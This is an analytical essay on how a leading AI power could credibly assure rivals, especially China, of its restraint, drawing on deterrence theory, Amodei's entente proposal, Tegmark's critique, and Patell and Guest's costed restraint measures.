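A government that can locate its rival's missiles may not intend to strike first, but its promise not to may be the only evidence the rival has. Deterrence depends on such promises as well as on threats. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that a threat of pain works only when paired with "the corresponding assurance" that the pain will not come if the victim complies. The victim has to know what the other side wants, and perhaps also what it doesn't want.

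In the attacker's formula, H is the value of holding back, and assurance keeps it from falling. For Iran's leaders, it collapsed after the first strikes of 2026.

### The security dilemma

Even a sincere promise of restraint can be hard to believe. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbour may think it is preparing to attack and arm in turn, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair a network or break into one.

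Experts disagree about how much the security dilemma explains the danger over Taiwan. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023), in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, want Washington and Taipei to assure Beijing more clearly about their intentions. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, agree that deterrence needs assurances but deny that the three governments are in a security dilemma. The term properly applies to states that mainly want to be safe, whereas China wants to change who governs Taiwan, and no promise about American intentions would remove that ambition.

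Chinese leaders can want Taiwan and also fear losing it for good. The Quincy Institute's *Deterrence in the Absence of Reassurance Is a Dangerous Game* (2024) argues that Beijing cares far more about preventing permanent separation than about avoiding a failed invasion. If so, even purely defensive weapons could provoke an attack if China's leaders thought Taiwan would declare independence once it had that protection.

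### What the entente offers a rival

Amodei's entente would have to assure autocracies that they will be safe if they attack nobody. Several of its aims make this difficult. He wants democracies to contain autocracies and weaken them from within, and a stable balance of power would not satisfy him. In January 2026 he warned that even if several powers had equally good AI, each could still use it to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI with which to resist. He suggested treating some uses of AI, including large-scale surveillance, as crimes against humanity. He also raised, without quite endorsing it, the stronger view that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists.

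To meet these demands, China's ruling party would have to change how it governs, and perhaps give up power. Leaving Taiwan alone would not be enough. The party would see a large American lead as dangerous even if American forces never attacked.

The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 is meant to help make restraint believable by admitting countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. A Gulf monarchy or Vietnam might find that attractive. Beijing is less likely to, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei also wants staying outside to become less and less attractive, so a government that will not join has less to gain from holding back.

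Amodei's supporters can reply that autocracies threaten democracies whatever the democracies promise. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though no NATO country was about to attack Russia. If the leader in AI becomes impossible to catch, as he fears, a democracy that held back would be relying on an autocracy's goodwill. It would face the same commitment problem, because it couldn't be sure the autocracy would keep a promise of restraint.

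Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, and that Amodei should ask which countries are aggressive abroad. The magazine goes too far in calling China "far more rational and trustworthy" than the United States, but the distinction is useful. An aggressive neighbour is a good reason to build strong defences but a much weaker reason to threaten its system of government, because such a threat gives even a cautious ruler a motive to fight.

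### Tegmark's suicide race and the CSIS case for restraint

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark objects to the entente on different grounds. He argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Both countries would then lose, whoever finished first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. An American promise of restraint would not reassure China's government if Americans could not control the system.

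Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. He includes today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. His strategy would therefore presumably allow the drones that might defend Taiwan. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it was safe. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they could press other countries to follow.

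This plan needs less trust than a treaty, but it works only if both governments believe that AGI is dangerous to its owner. Amodei takes that danger seriously but expects developers to manage it, so his disagreement with Tegmark is as much about this technical forecast as about China.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint, which foreign policy scholars use to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the domestic economy. They think nuclear weapons already keep the United States secure, so a gap in AI matters only if it becomes large enough to endanger the American homeland. They don't think China's pursuit of AI dominance poses that danger. They would rely less on trade restrictions, partly because China can retaliate. It processes 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, which AI hardware requires. They would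 also replace some soldiers with drones and spend less on defence.

Such a policy would give China less to fear, but it might also give China less reason to expect American help for Taiwan, whose chip industry Lonergan and Jensen admit the United States cannot easily move home. A government that judges every threat by the safety of its own territory would struggle to convince Beijing that it would fight for an island 11,000 km away.

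### How a leading state could bind itself

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could keep its lead and still reassure its rivals. They use "restraint" more narrowly than Lonergan and Jensen do, to mean a US promise not to threaten another country's survival. The promise would apply even if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is even likely to be possible, but a rival that feared one might attack.

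The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, governments change. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 under an understanding with the United States and Britain, and in 2011 different leaders of both countries helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

Costly signals that work for threats can fail for promises of restraint. Suppose a preventive attack by China would do 30 units of damage to the United States, and that dominating the world would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 units to avoid the attack. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it would avoid the attack and then dominate the world. The aggressive government would therefore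 match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make, so China couldn't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise can make that promise believable, provided the penalty exceeds 100. Even an aggressive government then does better by keeping its word, so China no longer has to guess which kind of government it faces. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought.

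Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several measures. The table gives some of the main ones, starting with those that need no new technology.

| Measure | What a rival could observe | Why it might still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | The same promises, repeated over years | Words are cheap, and a new president can drop them |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI models are trained to follow | The published rules | The military could retrain its own copy to ignore them |
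| A bigger role for Congress before a first strike | The law, and any debate or vote | Covert or very fast attacks might escape it |
| Chips held abroad, which the host could seize or destroy | The buildings and the chips | The loss may be small beside the gains from dominance |
| "Active shields", weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | The weapons, if inspectors could examine them | The United States might have other weapons, or fool the sensors |
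| Automatic shutdown of military data centres after an American first strike | Tests of the mechanism | Engineers could build new systems without it |

Even the simpler measures can fail because of details. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest also suggest closing the loophole that lets the Pentagon tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret programmes. They warn that special rules for AI weapons could lead China to think such weapons are close.

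Holding chips abroad is the most interesting of the speculative ideas, because American companies could keep using the chips remotely while the host country held them as a guarantee of American restraint. The host would have to be independent enough to act against Washington, but Congress would probably accept only a close American ally, which China would probably not trust to do so.

The strongest assurance would be for the United States to build only AI that cannot help with conquest. To believe it had done so, China would have to confirm that no known American system could help and that no secret system existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of the AI chips in the United States. Even an AI that only did materials science might lead to a new weapon, because research has many uses.

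### Convinced and uncertain rivals

A rival does not need complete reassurance. In the model that Patell and Guest use, it refrains from attacking if

chance of being overrun ≤ cost of preventive war ÷ harm of being overrun

If China would lose 20 units from a war and 100 from being overrun, it can tolerate up to a 20% risk of being overrun. That risk depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would abuse it. With invented figures, a convinced rival and an uncertain one estimate very different risks.

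| | Convinced rival | Uncertain rival |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 100% | 50% |
| The United States gets it, if it is possible | 100% | 60% |
| Washington would abuse it | 80% | 80% |
| Total risk | 80% | 24% |
| Highest chance of abuse the rival can tolerate | 20% | 67% |

American measures would have to cut the convinced rival's fear of abuse from 80% to 20%. For the uncertain rival, a cut from 80% to 67% is enough, and a few modest measures might achieve that. The promise is also easier to believe if a rival expects to catch up, because it then has to hold only until that happens. Anthropic hopes that tighter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and a promise might hold for that long.

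This supports Mueller's advice not to oversell AI to a nervous rival. Restraint is easiest to demonstrate early, while the effects of AI are still in doubt, but at that stage few politicians in Washington will see a reason to accept the sacrifices it requires.

### What rivals saw in 2026

Chinese officials can also judge American promises by American conduct. Before the war with Iran, Current Affairs listed the seizure of Venezuela's president, pressure for regime change in Iran and Cuba, and a threat to take Greenland by force. Lonergan and Jensen also found the administration's overseas raids and "threats of land grabs" at odds with restraint. The opening strikes on Iran then killed its supreme leader. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a democracy and a NATO member, so even joining an American-led coalition may not seem to protect a country completely from American force.

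The war also removed one way to reassure China. In FPRI's *Balancing Acts* (2025), Aaron Glasserman suggested that the United States could offset tension elsewhere by showing China, in the Middle East, that it did not seek conflict. Less than a year later, American forces were fighting there and Gulf oil had stopped flowing.

None of the governments that Washington attacked or tried to topple had nuclear weapons. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States treats nuclear powers with more care. That conclusion would reassure the planner as long as China's nuclear forces could survive an attack, but it would also make an American lead in AI look more dangerous, because that lead might expose those forces.

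### Whether a lab's limits can reassure anyone

Frontier labs set conditions on how armed forces use their models, and in principle these conditions could serve as a promise of restraint to rivals. The limits that Anthropic defended in February 2026 were poorly suited to that purpose. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect China. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that current models are unreliable. Anthropic's terms also already permitted offensive cyber operations.

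In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui observe that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. They think a framework meant to protect humanity would apply everywhere, and they suspect him of trying to repair relations with the Trump administration. Amodei says such weapons may be needed against foreign aggressors such as Russia, but under either explanation China remains a possible target.

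A lab's refusal also does not bind the government. The Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified systems within about seven months, so a Chinese planner who relied on Anthropic's terms would have been protected for less than a year. The dispute may even have made American restraint less believable, since it showed Washington punishing a company for insisting on limits.

Chinese analysts may not separate companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. Such readers could easily take Amodei's wish to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies as a sign of government policy, but dismiss the limits he sets as one firm's preference.

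Limits would reassure rivals more if Congress wrote them into law for every supplier. Labs could help by finding ways to make a model follow its rules reliably and to let outsiders check that it does. Neither is possible yet with the certainty a frightened rival would want.

### Denial weapons and general superiority

Weapons that can only stop an invasion give a rival less to fear. Suppose drones and mines around Taiwan would cut China's chance of success to 40%, and a general American lead in AI would do the same. In the running example, attacking is then worth −10 to China either way, so it attacks only if it expects peace to be worse than that.

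| American or Taiwanese policy | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial weapons, with assurances about Taiwan's status | −10 | −5 | Hold back |
| Denial weapons that seem to protect a move to independence | −10 | −15 | Attack |
| General superiority, with open hostility to China's government | −10 | −30 | Attack |

The values of holding back are guesses, but there are physical reasons for the order of the first and last rows. The weapons in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan do not have to reach across the strait, so they could sink a fleet without being able to hit a Chinese city. By contrast, a general lead in AI might also help the United States track China's missile submarines, break into its command networks or stir up opposition at home. The distinction is imperfect because the larger drones the Pentagon wants for the Pacific may fly much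 farther, and even short-range ones could reach the mainland from the islands Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast.

Researchers on both sides of the argument about assurance also support denial. Glaser and colleagues want a "porcupine strategy" for Taiwan, with coastal and air defences and reserves of food and fuel. Kuo and colleagues back their call for stronger Taiwanese defences. The second row of the table shows why to combine these defences with a political promise, for instance that Washington does not support a declaration of independence.

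General superiority can do some things that denial weapons cannot, such as helping to break a distant blockade or keeping pace with unforeseen Chinese advances. Only general superiority could serve Amodei's wish to limit repression inside China, which is a large part of why it is frightening. A lab that wanted to help deter an invasion while causing the least alarm could begin by finding flaws in Taiwan's power grid so that engineers can repair them. It would have good reason to refuse to help track China's missile submarines, although the Pentagon could then ask another lab.
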